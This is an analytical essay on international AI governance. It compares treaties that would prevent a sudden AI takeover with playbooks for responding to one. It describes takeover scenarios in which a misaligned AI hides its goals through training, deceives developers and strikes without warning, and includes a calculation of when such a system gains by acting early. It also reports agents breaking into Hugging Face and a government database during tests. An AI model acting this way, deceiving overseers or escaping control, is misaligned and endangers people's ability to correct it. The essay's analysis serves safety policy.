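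Chesterman and Hall propose starting without the United States and China, the two countries that cause the deadlock. A coalition of willing states, scientific bodies and companies would found the agency and add members over time. Candidates include Britain, France, Germany, India, Japan and the Gulf states. The agency would need the United States and China in the long run, but they could not delay its founding. Chesterman and Hall also think the rivalry between the two gets too much attention, because every government has the same difficulty overseeing technology in private hands.

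Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) argue in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* that the world must govern AI as it has governed nuclear weapons and infectious diseases. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü used to run the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. In an earlier statement for The Elders, a group of former leaders, Robinson called for binding rules agreed by all countries and said that voluntary deals between companies and a few states were not enough. Such rules would be much harder to achieve than Chesterman and Hall's agency, which could open with twenty members, because they need the governments that Leicht says have no reason to sign.

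The precedents also give some reason to doubt that states will agree before a crisis. Most of the nuclear treaties came after Hiroshima, and many after the Cuban missile crisis, so they governed a danger that everyone had already seen.

Leicht wants awareness and drafts, and the agency proposed by Chesterman and Hall would spread awareness and could write drafts. They disagree mainly about whether to create a standing body. On that question, the record of earlier crises favours Chesterman and Hall, because working contacts and data systems lasted better than decisions made in advance, and drafts alone provide neither. The Option Space, a newsletter that compared past disasters in several fields, similarly found that cooperation after a warning depends on five conditions that must already be in place. Where they were missing, even severe incidents could lead to poor responses.

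### Geneva and New York in 2026

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, under co-chairs from El Salvador and Estonia. The resolution that created the UN's scientific panel also set up the dialogue, which is open to every member state. It is an annual forum for discussion, not negotiation, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, and the United States had spoken out against UN governance of AI the day before its launch in September 2025. The United States and China are also moving further apart, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Even if the dialogue could negotiate, it would get little done in two days a year, and a text that needed three sessions would not be finished until 2028.

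On 23 September, France convened what the Center on International Cooperation calls the UN Security Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. The French foreign minister urged states to write common rules within the UN. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied for the United States that dialogue must not be allowed to "drift toward global governance", and that worries about control were no reason to pause development or constrain it with a new global structure (Borenstein and Peltz, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, Associated Press, 2026). He had already told a summit in New Delhi in February that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026).

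China took the opposite position. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI and hoped for an early global framework with broad support. He also called for better emergency response and cross-border coordination, according to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). He invited more countries to join the World AI Cooperation Organization, a new intergovernmental body in Shanghai that China had proposed.

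Beijing is an obstacle as well as Washington. It gives up little by supporting a UN framework as long as the United States refuses one. Fu also criticised exclusive technology blocs and defended each country's right to choose its own AI. Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026) reports that he opposed using technological advantage to violate other states' sovereignty in a second Council speech on 24 November. These views are hard to reconcile with the foreign inspectors and chip export ban in MIRI's draft treaty, and even harder with foreign engineers disconnecting a Chinese server. Xinhua's accounts of the speeches mention no offer to admit inspectors.

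Russia, which also has a veto, wanted each state to set its own controls and any dialogue to proceed by consensus (Shang and Tan, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*). Britain plans to seek a single set of global safety standards when it chairs the G20 in 2027. The United States, which is also a G20 member, will raise the same objection there.

The company executives who addressed the Council asked for more than the American government was willing to discuss, but they did not ask for a limit on training. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring what models can do. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons (Xinhua). A convention has outlawed those weapons since the 1970s, but it has no inspectors, so a new promise would add little by itself. Amodei also proposed developing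 ways to check what other countries' models can do, which would add more but be much harder to agree on.

Two days after Kratsios spoke, the United States and China announced their channel for AI incidents. The United States evidently accepts some arrangements with a rival but objects to bodies that might have authority over it. Leicht's prediction that Washington would take part in bilateral deals and little else was fairly accurate.

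His second premise holds up less well now, because foreign ministries have noticed AI. In that month's General Assembly debate, 128 of 194 speakers mentioned it, compared with five delegations four years earlier. But their concerns ranged from human control to fair access, and a government that mainly fears being cut off from AI will not want the same treaty as one that fears losing control of it.

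### Thirteen years on autonomous weapons

The talks on autonomous weapons show that having plenty of time does not guarantee a binding agreement when the states with the technology are unwilling. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion under a UN convention on conventional weapons, governments in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for weapons that choose and attack targets without a person's control. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to draft a text. Most states wanted a binding agreement, but the United States and Russia were among the reluctant ones, according to AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The convention's 128 parties could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding agreement, and Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous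 weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) calls the result minimal.

So the process will have taken at least 15 years to produce a text that may bind nobody. Meanwhile, armies have begun using the weapons, which were only speculative when the process started. This strongly supports Leicht's third premise, but the convention works by consensus, and other forums have moved much faster. When talks on landmines stalled under the same convention in 1996, Canada invited willing states to negotiate elsewhere. They had a treaty ready to sign 14 months later, though the United States, Russia and China never joined it.

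Chesterman and Hall's coalition has promise because it would resemble the landmine campaign, but countries without large AI developers would have less reason to join. Giving up landmines makes a country's own fields safer whatever Russia does, but promising not to train a dangerous model would gain these countries almost nothing, because the model that threatens them will come from somewhere else.

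Contrary to Leicht, the smaller powers do have some leverage. The Netherlands could withhold ASML's chipmaking machines, and large markets can shut out companies that break their rules. *Statement* (Aguirre 2026) urges every country to shut out such companies. Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the race to superintelligence. But the Dutch government relies on American protection, so it is hard to imagine it cutting off chipmakers over Washington's objections. Market bans also don't cover models that a company uses only internally, and a takeoff would probably start with one of those.

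### What can go ahead without Washington and Beijing

The deadlock does not affect every contribution equally. The table sorts the measures examined so far by whose agreement each one needs.

| Measure | Who has to agree | Is a binding agreement necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Verified limit on training runs | The United States and China first, then chipmaking states and others | Yes |
| General halt to AI research in an emergency | The United States and China | Yes, or matching national orders that each can check |
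| Alerts between Washington and Beijing | The two governments | No, and they have announced a channel |
| Scientific assessments and common definitions of incidents | Any group of states | No |
| Outside access to evidence about unreleased models | The government where the company is based | No, national law is enough |
| Isolating named servers on request | States that host data centres | No, agencies could sign a memorandum |
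| Foreign action against servers in a state that cannot act in time | That state and those it authorises | Yes, but only among the states concerned |
| Draft treaties for later use | Nobody | No |

The measures that would prevent an emergency need both the United States and China to take part. This is unfortunate, because prevention matters most in a fast takeoff, which leaves little time to respond. Most measures that would speed up a response do not need both countries, so a coalition of other states could still help. If 30 states with large data centres agreed to isolate servers on receiving an authenticated warning, an escaped model would have fewer places to run, even if neither the United States nor China had signed.

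Several of these steps also make a later agreement between the two powers easier. Common definitions would settle part of its text, and inspectors could practise in countries that volunteer. In September, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, and they would be natural hosts. So far they have agreed only on a principle, and opening a data centre to inspection would be much harder to accept.

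### Waiting for a crisis

The case for reacting well assumes that people will survive the first severe event with working governments, and that they will understand what happened. Each of Leicht's historical examples meets the first assumption. Britain and the United States had won their war before they limited their navies, and Iran had no bomb when it signed its nuclear deal. Leicht lists the spread of superintelligence to rogue groups as a possible trigger, but sets aside its first appearance. If the first severe event is an AI system taking control, governments will not be able to negotiate a response afterwards.

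Even a survivable crisis may move too quickly for states to negotiate a response. The Washington conference took twelve weeks, the Chernobyl conventions five months, and the final Iran deal 20 months from the interim agreement. That is fast for diplomacy, but even twelve weeks would be most or all of a fast takeoff. The Chernobyl reactor had also stopped burning before the negotiators met, whereas an AI emergency might still be getting worse during the talks.

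The second assumption is hard to reconcile with the deadlock thesis. Wilkinson and colleagues say that governments cannot agree on basic facts about AI, and that companies hold most of the evidence. A crisis would solve neither problem and could worsen both, since the company at fault would have more to hide and each government would have someone to blame. They see the danger and recommend preparing in advance to explain a crisis to the public. But two months after the break-in at Hugging Face, a modest event with detailed logs, experts were still arguing over whether it showed a misaligned AI or a careless company. A government could also respond to a disaster by speeding up AI development, having seen how powerful the technology is.

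In reply to some of this, Leicht expects "not one big moment" for international governance but many small ones, so states could learn from incidents that do limited damage. The odds favour him if incidents arrive at random. If survivable incidents outnumber catastrophes by 20 to one, there is only a 1 in 21 chance, or about 5%, that a catastrophe comes first, and a 78% chance that at least five survivable incidents come before the first catastrophe.

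Real incidents will not arrive at random, though. Weaker systems come first and do less damage, which improves the odds of an early warning. But the warnings come from systems clumsy enough to get caught, so states may learn little from twenty break-ins by careless agents about a system that can wait for a better opportunity.

The incidents of summer 2026 were small and nobody died, but they seem to have prompted governments to act. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics, as Australia's prime minister revealed on the day the Security Council met. By 25 September, 71 days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, the Council had held its meeting, 22 countries had issued their declaration, and Washington and Beijing had announced their channel. Some of this would have happened anyway, since Xi's visit was an obvious occasion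 for a deal. Still, governments did more about loss of control in those ten weeks than in the preceding year.

They did not come close to limiting training, and further incidents of the same size may move them less. Leicht notes that policymakers are getting used to AI progress and that a "wake-up call" is becoming less likely, which counts against his hope for many small moments. Wilkinson and colleagues add that the chance to act after a crisis ends as soon as attention moves on. Drafters could match each proposal to the kind of incident most likely to win support for it. Another break-in by a runaway agent might get the memorandum on isolating servers signed, and a theft of model weights could do the same for tighter security rules, but limits on training would probably require a worse incident.

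This approach needs months between incidents. If a takeoff lasted six weeks, the second and third incidents could happen while diplomats were still asking their capitals for instructions about the first.

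## What is left if an AI takes over without warning?

States can learn from small incidents only if some happen before the catastrophe. In a sudden takeover, the first incident that nobody could dismiss would be the takeover itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, has long argued that a conflict with a superintelligence would happen this suddenly. If he is right, governments could prepare an excellent response plan and never get the chance to use it.

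### How a sudden takeover would work

Yudkowsky published his reasons as a list in June 2022, and MIRI's *AGI Ruin* is a later, edited version. He starts by claiming that an AI could harm people without hating them, because almost any goal is easier to reach if the AI has more resources and nobody can switch it off. A capable system with goals of its own would therefore have reason to plan what Bostrom called a treacherous turn, and Yudkowsky expects it not to act openly until it is nearly certain to win.

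The AI would also need the means to win. In Yudkowsky's usual example, a system with internet access designs microscopic machines, orders the ingredients from ordinary suppliers and persuades someone who doesn't know he is dealing with an AI to combine them. The machines multiply, spread around the world and kill everyone at a set time. He offers this as the least that a superintelligence could manage. He thinks defeat could look like everyone on Earth dropping dead "within the same second".

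Yudkowsky suspects that an AI would first seriously consider a takeover only when it fully expected to win and saw little to gain from waiting another month. Testing a weaker model would not show developers how the stronger one would choose, because the weaker model would not really have the option. Developers can test weak systems as often as they like, but a mistake with a strong enough one would leave nobody to correct it. He guesses that about half of the ways a superintelligence's goals could go wrong would first appear after it had begun to deceive its developers.

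Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the case to a general audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Will there be warning shots?*, on the book's website, they write that "Superintelligences don't give warning shots." MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* describes a superintelligence that makes itself "indispensable or undetectable" until it can strike. Even if people distrusted an indispensable system, they might be unable to switch it off because hospitals, power grids and armies no longer worked without it.

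MIRI reports that its research leaders would put the chance of extinction above 90% if governments do not respond aggressively. Few others are so confident. A reviewer in Lawfare objects that MIRI's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, does not settle how hard it is to give an AI the right goals, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, or what will happen before the first superhuman system.

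But an abrupt takeover is possible even if Yudkowsky is far too confident. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who disputes much of Yudkowsky's 2022 list, accepts in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that there is a good chance of an AI "coup" that leaves people little opportunity to resist. He also warns that there may be no clear alarm beforehand.

### The case that slow institutions would be useless

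A critic could use this scenario to dismiss slow institutions altogether. The following argument is a reconstruction, because the people who defend its premises do not share its conclusion:

1. A misaligned AI that is able to take over will give no recognised warning.
2. Without a warning, nobody can respond in time.
3. If nobody can respond, response playbooks and advance approvals are useless.
4. Only an international agreement could prevent the takeover, and states will not reach one in time.
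5. Slow institutions therefore have nothing to contribute.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that there will be no warning, and they think humanity has essentially lost once a rogue superintelligence exists. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A Cognitive Instrument on the Terminal Contest*, comes closest to claiming that plans are useless. It argues that any deliberative oversight is "obsolete upon arrival" because training compute doubles in less than a year while treaties take years or decades. Leicht considers preventive international governance "nearly impossible".

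These writers could not accept each other's premises. Leicht wants governments to prepare their reactions, which only makes sense if they will have time to react. Yudkowsky and Soares must think agreement is possible, since they want states to agree on a halt. The forum post's argument is about speed, so it does not work against a rule already in force, which applies however long it took to negotiate.

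The claims about warning and response also do not apply to prevention. Inspectors who enforce a training limit look for chips, buildings and people. They do not need to know an AI system's goals, and the system that the limit is meant to prevent cannot deceive them because it has not been trained.

This is why the people most worried about a sudden takeover are also among the keenest on an international agreement. In 2022, Yudkowsky wrote that joint restraint by the leading developers would only postpone disaster unless progress in both hardware and software stopped worldwide. He and Soares now propose halting both by limiting chips and banning research. They do not expect monitoring to last forever. *If Anyone Builds It* says the world will eventually need some other way out, and suggests that making humans smarter could help solve misalignment.

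### What could still defeat prevention

The remaining objections to prevention are the claim that states will not agree and two practical problems, hidden projects and models that already exist. A sudden takeover would make both practical problems worse.

Christiano acknowledges that this kind of coordination has often failed, even when the stakes were clear and the temptation to cheat was much smaller. But he thinks the chance that governments will restrict powerful computers through ordinary policy is much higher than Yudkowsky's estimate of humanity's chance of survival. Anyone who shares Yudkowsky's pessimism about everything else should therefore pursue a treaty, even if its prospects are poor.

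States also do not have to agree on everything at once. Scher and colleagues outline a version of their treaty that governments could introduce in stages. In *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, also from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that states might begin with smaller steps that do not restrict research but keep a later shutdown possible. One such step would be a register of large chip clusters. It would not stop a takeover by itself, but it would save governments months of searching for the clusters at the start of a halt.

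Hidden projects are more dangerous if takeovers come without warning, because no earlier incident helps inspectors find them. Suppose a secret project would take eight months to find. If its AI system behaves badly in month five and somebody notices, the incident can help inspectors find the project sooner. If the system behaves perfectly until it takes over in month seven, inspectors are a month too late. An agreement might therefore be adequate against AI systems that misbehave early but not against those that wait until they can take over.

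Yudkowsky and Soares answer that states should act while hiding is hard. *How would stopping everyone be possible without installing spyware on every computer?*, another page from If Anyone Builds It, points out that in 2025 nobody knew of large numbers of secret chip factories. But companies were already trying to open more factories, and Scher and colleagues expect verification to get harder as hardware spreads. A limit on chips would also increase the reward for finding algorithms that need fewer of them, and those algorithms would help a small hidden project.

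Existing models are harder to deal with, because a ban on new training does not remove them. Yudkowsky and Soares oppose a wait-and-see approach because nobody knows where the critical thresholds are. For the same reason, nobody can be sure that the last model trained before a halt is below them. Scher and colleagues meant their halt to begin before AI systems could automate AI research, and AI systems have moved closer to that point since they wrote.

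A halt to training would still prevent developers from replacing a model that cannot take over with one that can. But if a company were already running a system that was hiding its aims and was almost strong enough to take over, the halt might give that system months to gather resources. This is another reason to restrict the use of the strongest models as well as training.

### How much the warning time matters

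A rough calculation with invented numbers shows when faster responses are worth more than prevention. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI system will attempt a takeover, that a timely response stops an attempt half the time, and that nothing else stops it.

| Warning time | Share of attempts | Is a two-month response in time? | Is a one-week response in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than a day | 40% | No | No |
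| One week to two months | 30% | No | Yes |
| More than two months | 30% | Yes | Yes |

If states need two months to respond, they are in time for 30% of attempts and stop half of those, or 15%. The risk of catastrophe is then 8.5% (10% × 0.85). A playbook that cuts the response time to one week puts them in time for 60% of attempts, so they stop 30% and the risk falls to 7.0%. If states instead still take two months to respond but make attempts a fifth rarer, for example by limiting training, the chance of an attempt falls from 10% to 8% and the risk of catastrophe is 6.8% (8% × 0.85). Doing both would reduce the risk to 5.6%.

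Prevention comes out slightly ahead, but this depends on the share of attempts that come without warning. The next table varies only that share and splits the remaining attempts equally between the two longer warning times.

| Share of attempts with less than a day's warning | Two-month response | One-week response | Attempts a fifth rarer, two-month response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.5% | 5.0% | 6.0% |
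| 20% | 8.0% | 6.0% | 6.4% |
| 40% | 8.5% | 7.0% | 6.8% |
| 70% | 9.3% | 8.5% | 7.4% |
| 100% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 8.0% |

If less than a third of attempts come without warning, the playbook reduces the risk more than prevention does, and above that prevention reduces it more. If every attempt comes without warning, the playbook leaves the risk at 10%, while prevention still lowers it to 8%. The sudden-takeover argument is right about playbooks only if it is certain that no attempt will give warning, because even a modest chance of warning gives a faster response some value.

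A halt would reduce the risk less if models built before it are also dangerous. Suppose every takeover attempt comes without warning and a strong treaty prevents four-fifths of attempts by new systems. If all the danger comes from new systems, the risk falls from 10% to 2%. If a quarter of the danger comes from models that already exist, the risk falls only to 4%, because the treaty does nothing about the 2.5 percentage points that come from those models.

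The calculation also treats warning times as fixed, although an AI system might adapt to the preparations. If it planned to strike only when it was nearly certain to win, it would have to become stronger before it could defeat a well-prepared world, which would give people more time to discover or replace it. But an AI that had studied the playbook would choose a method that gave no warning, so the playbook could not stop the attempts that still took place.

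### Would smaller incidents come first?

Nobody can measure the share of attempts that would come without warning, but people have argued about whether weaker AI systems would reveal the danger first. Christiano thinks they will, because developers train AI systems to do impressive things and training weeds out systems that hold back. He argues that by the time one system could build the machines in Yudkowsky's story, others would already have done something slightly less impressive.

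This is a good reason to doubt that an AI could conceal its abilities throughout training, but a weaker reason to doubt that it could conceal its goals. If a system had the goal of surviving training, a good strategy would be to perform very well and behave as its developers wanted. Governments might then know roughly how capable AI had become without knowing that it was dangerous.

Some AI systems might expose themselves by attempting a takeover before they are likely to succeed. Companies replace their models often, so a system with its own goals may not be able to wait for the ideal moment. Suppose it has a 20% chance of winning if it acts now and a 90% chance if it is still running in six months, but only a 15% chance of still running by then. Waiting gives it a 13.5% chance of success, so acting now is its better option, even though four out of five such attempts would fail. A system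 that could hide a copy of itself, or expected its successor to share its goals, would have less reason to hurry.

The chance of a warning also depends on how many systems with hidden aims developers build before one that is strong enough to take over. Suppose they build 20. If each has a 10% chance of revealing its aims, there is an 88% chance that at least one does. If each has only a 2% chance, this falls to 33%. Both figures would be lower if the systems came from the same company and had learned to hide in the same way, because they would tend to succeed or fail together.

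The record so far supports each side in part. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the break-in a "warning shot", though OpenAI staff had seen early signs in May, and the people handling the July response did not recognise their importance. The incident shows that AI systems can take serious unauthorised actions long before they can take over, but the agents involved were trying to pass a test, not to hide long-term aims.

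*Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, a LessWrong post, observes that the sharp jump in capabilities that Yudkowsky expected has not come, even though companies already use AI heavily in AI research. Commenters replied that people still supervise most of that research, so the jump may come later. One added that Anthropic's checks for hidden aims depend heavily on models not yet being able to hide those aims. According to another, Christiano, the best-known advocate of gradual progress, now puts only a 40% chance on a slow takeoff, which he defines as the world economy doubling over four years before it first doubles in one.

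Even if smaller incidents come first, they may come too late. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* quotes the researcher Joe Carlsmith, who considered in 2021 what would follow if very little time separated the first significant warnings from highly capable AI systems. The page also lists the counterargument that AI will help people detect and respond to dangers faster. That helps only if the AI systems used for this are themselves trustworthy.

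People also have to draw the right lesson. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, a 2026 post that favours a halt, lists what an incident needs to lead to effective action. It has to be likely, early enough to leave time, vivid, sudden and surprising. People must blame AI for it, turn against further development, and have a suitable policy ready. The post concludes that it is quite plausible that no incident will produce an appropriate response.

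A pandemic that someone caused with the help of AI would be terrifying, but investigators might never establish AI's part in it, since they still cannot agree on the origin of COVID-19. Governments might also decide they needed more advanced AI to develop treatments. An attack on a power grid or pipeline would be easier to connect to AI, but might lead to more spending on AI for cyber defence. When hackers forced the Colonial Pipeline to shut down in 2021, Americans queued for petrol and the White House got involved. Attacks on Ukraine's grid in 2015 and 2016 were more sophisticated, but few people outside the security world remember them.

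Yudkowsky and Soares are similarly doubtful. They point out that governments did not ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though many experts thought COVID-19 might have leaked from a laboratory. They also compare AI with the Apollo programme, where a fire killed three astronauts in 1967. The engineers understood every part of the spacecraft, so they could work out the probable cause and fix it. AI developers cannot trace a model's misbehaviour to its cause in this way, so an equally severe AI accident might teach them much less.

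All of this makes it more important to draft policies in advance rather than wait for a warning. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* does not consider whether a policy is available when it assesses each incident, because people can prepare one whatever the incident turns out to be. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point using the attacks of 11 September 2001. The United States responded partly by overthrowing the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to do so. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a minor AI disaster could similarly lead to a ban on superintelligence if people in many governments had prepared for it. Leicht gives similar advice, although he expects to survive the crisis and they fear that there may be only one.

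### False assurance

A slow institution could fail to help, and it could also do harm if governments trusted it so much that they allowed companies to take risks they would otherwise have forbidden.

In the invented example, the one-week playbook lowers the risk from 8.5% to 7.0%. If it also made officials so confident that the chance of an attempt rose by about a fifth, from 10% to 12.1%, the risk would return to 8.5%. If every attempt came without warning, the playbook would have no benefit, and any added confidence would only raise the risk.

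The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US Congress, shows how this could happen. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it on 23 July 2026, a week after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it. This would be valuable once somebody had caught a dangerous system. But no official will order the shutdown of a system that seems to be behaving well, and people who hear about a "kill switch" may assume that someone can always use it.

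The bill would also require developers to report certain events, such as a model hiding its abilities from monitors, but only when they happened outside structured testing. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test, so the bill might not have required OpenAI to report the incident, even though the sponsors cite it as an example. Legislators could easily close that gap, but they might then feel that they had dealt with the problem.

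A weak treaty could create the same false sense of safety on a larger scale. If states declared every training run below some limit acceptable, companies could treat staying under the limit as proof of safety. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* leaves open how to tell which imperfect policies lead towards effective governance and which lead away from it. One reasonable test is whether a measure creates something that a stricter agreement would need. A register of chips or a corps of trained inspectors passes this test, but a declaration that AI should remain safe does not.

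There are two good replies to the worry about false assurance. First, a playbook can make a government less cautious only if it was already cautious, and the US government has already rejected a pause without a playbook to reassure it. Second, planners can be open about what their plan cannot do. Every exercise could include an AI system that gives no warning, so that ministers regularly see their response fail. That might do more for prevention than another report, although officials who organise exercises usually prefer to show that their plans work.

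### Scarce effort and postponed laws

Diplomats who understand AI are probably scarce, and working on a playbook takes time they could spend on something else. Leicht makes this complaint about prevention. He thinks policy institutes spend too much time on agreements that states will never sign, and mentions a proposal for an AI organisation modelled on Intelsat, the body that ran the first international communications satellites. He would move most of this effort to preparing reactions. Anyone who expects a takeover without warning should want to move effort from preparing reactions to prevention.

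The right division depends on the chance of agreement as well as the benefit. In the invented example where 40% of attempts come without warning, the one-week playbook would lower the risk by 1.5 percentage points. If states have an even chance of agreeing on it, pursuing it would lower the risk by 0.75 points on average. A treaty that prevented a fifth of attempts would lower the risk by 1.7 points, so it would need a 44% chance of success to match that average. A treaty that prevented four-fifths of attempts would lower the risk by 6.8 points and would need only an 11% chance.

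So it can make sense to work on a strong treaty that will probably fail, but a weak treaty is worth the effort only if it is nearly as achievable as the playbook. This goes against the usual diplomatic instinct to weaken a treaty so that more countries will sign it. The reasoning also assumes that work on a treaty competes with work on the playbook, which is only partly true. Negotiators need the same definitions and contacts in foreign capitals for both. Inspectors could use a list of large data centres to enforce a limit, and emergency staff could use it to see where an escaped model might run.

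Slow talks could also give governments a reason to postpone their own laws. Companies can argue that national rules would be useless or damaging until every country adopts them, and sometimes they would be right. Leahy and Alfour, in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, want a prohibition on superintelligence but oppose a ban on new American data centres. They argue that such a ban would weaken the United States, while developers could still build dangerous systems abroad or in existing data centres.

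That reasoning applies to measures that put a country at a disadvantage if it takes them alone, but not to a law that makes companies secure their model weights, monitor their models during training and limit what those models can do inside the company. Such a law makes a takeover less likely wherever it is in force, even if no other country copies it. Lieu and Moran drafted their bill without waiting for a treaty. The draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face made the break-in public, so they could introduce it while the incident was still in the news, although introducing a bill is much easier than passing one.

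Negotiators can reduce the danger of delay by stating from the start that countries may adopt stricter rules while the talks continue. This matters especially for a sudden takeover, because if anything can give even a few minutes' warning of one, it is probably a monitoring system inside the company that is allowed to cut off a model without waiting for a person to decide. National governments can require such systems now, and a government that waited for a treaty would give up the only kind of response that might be fast enough.
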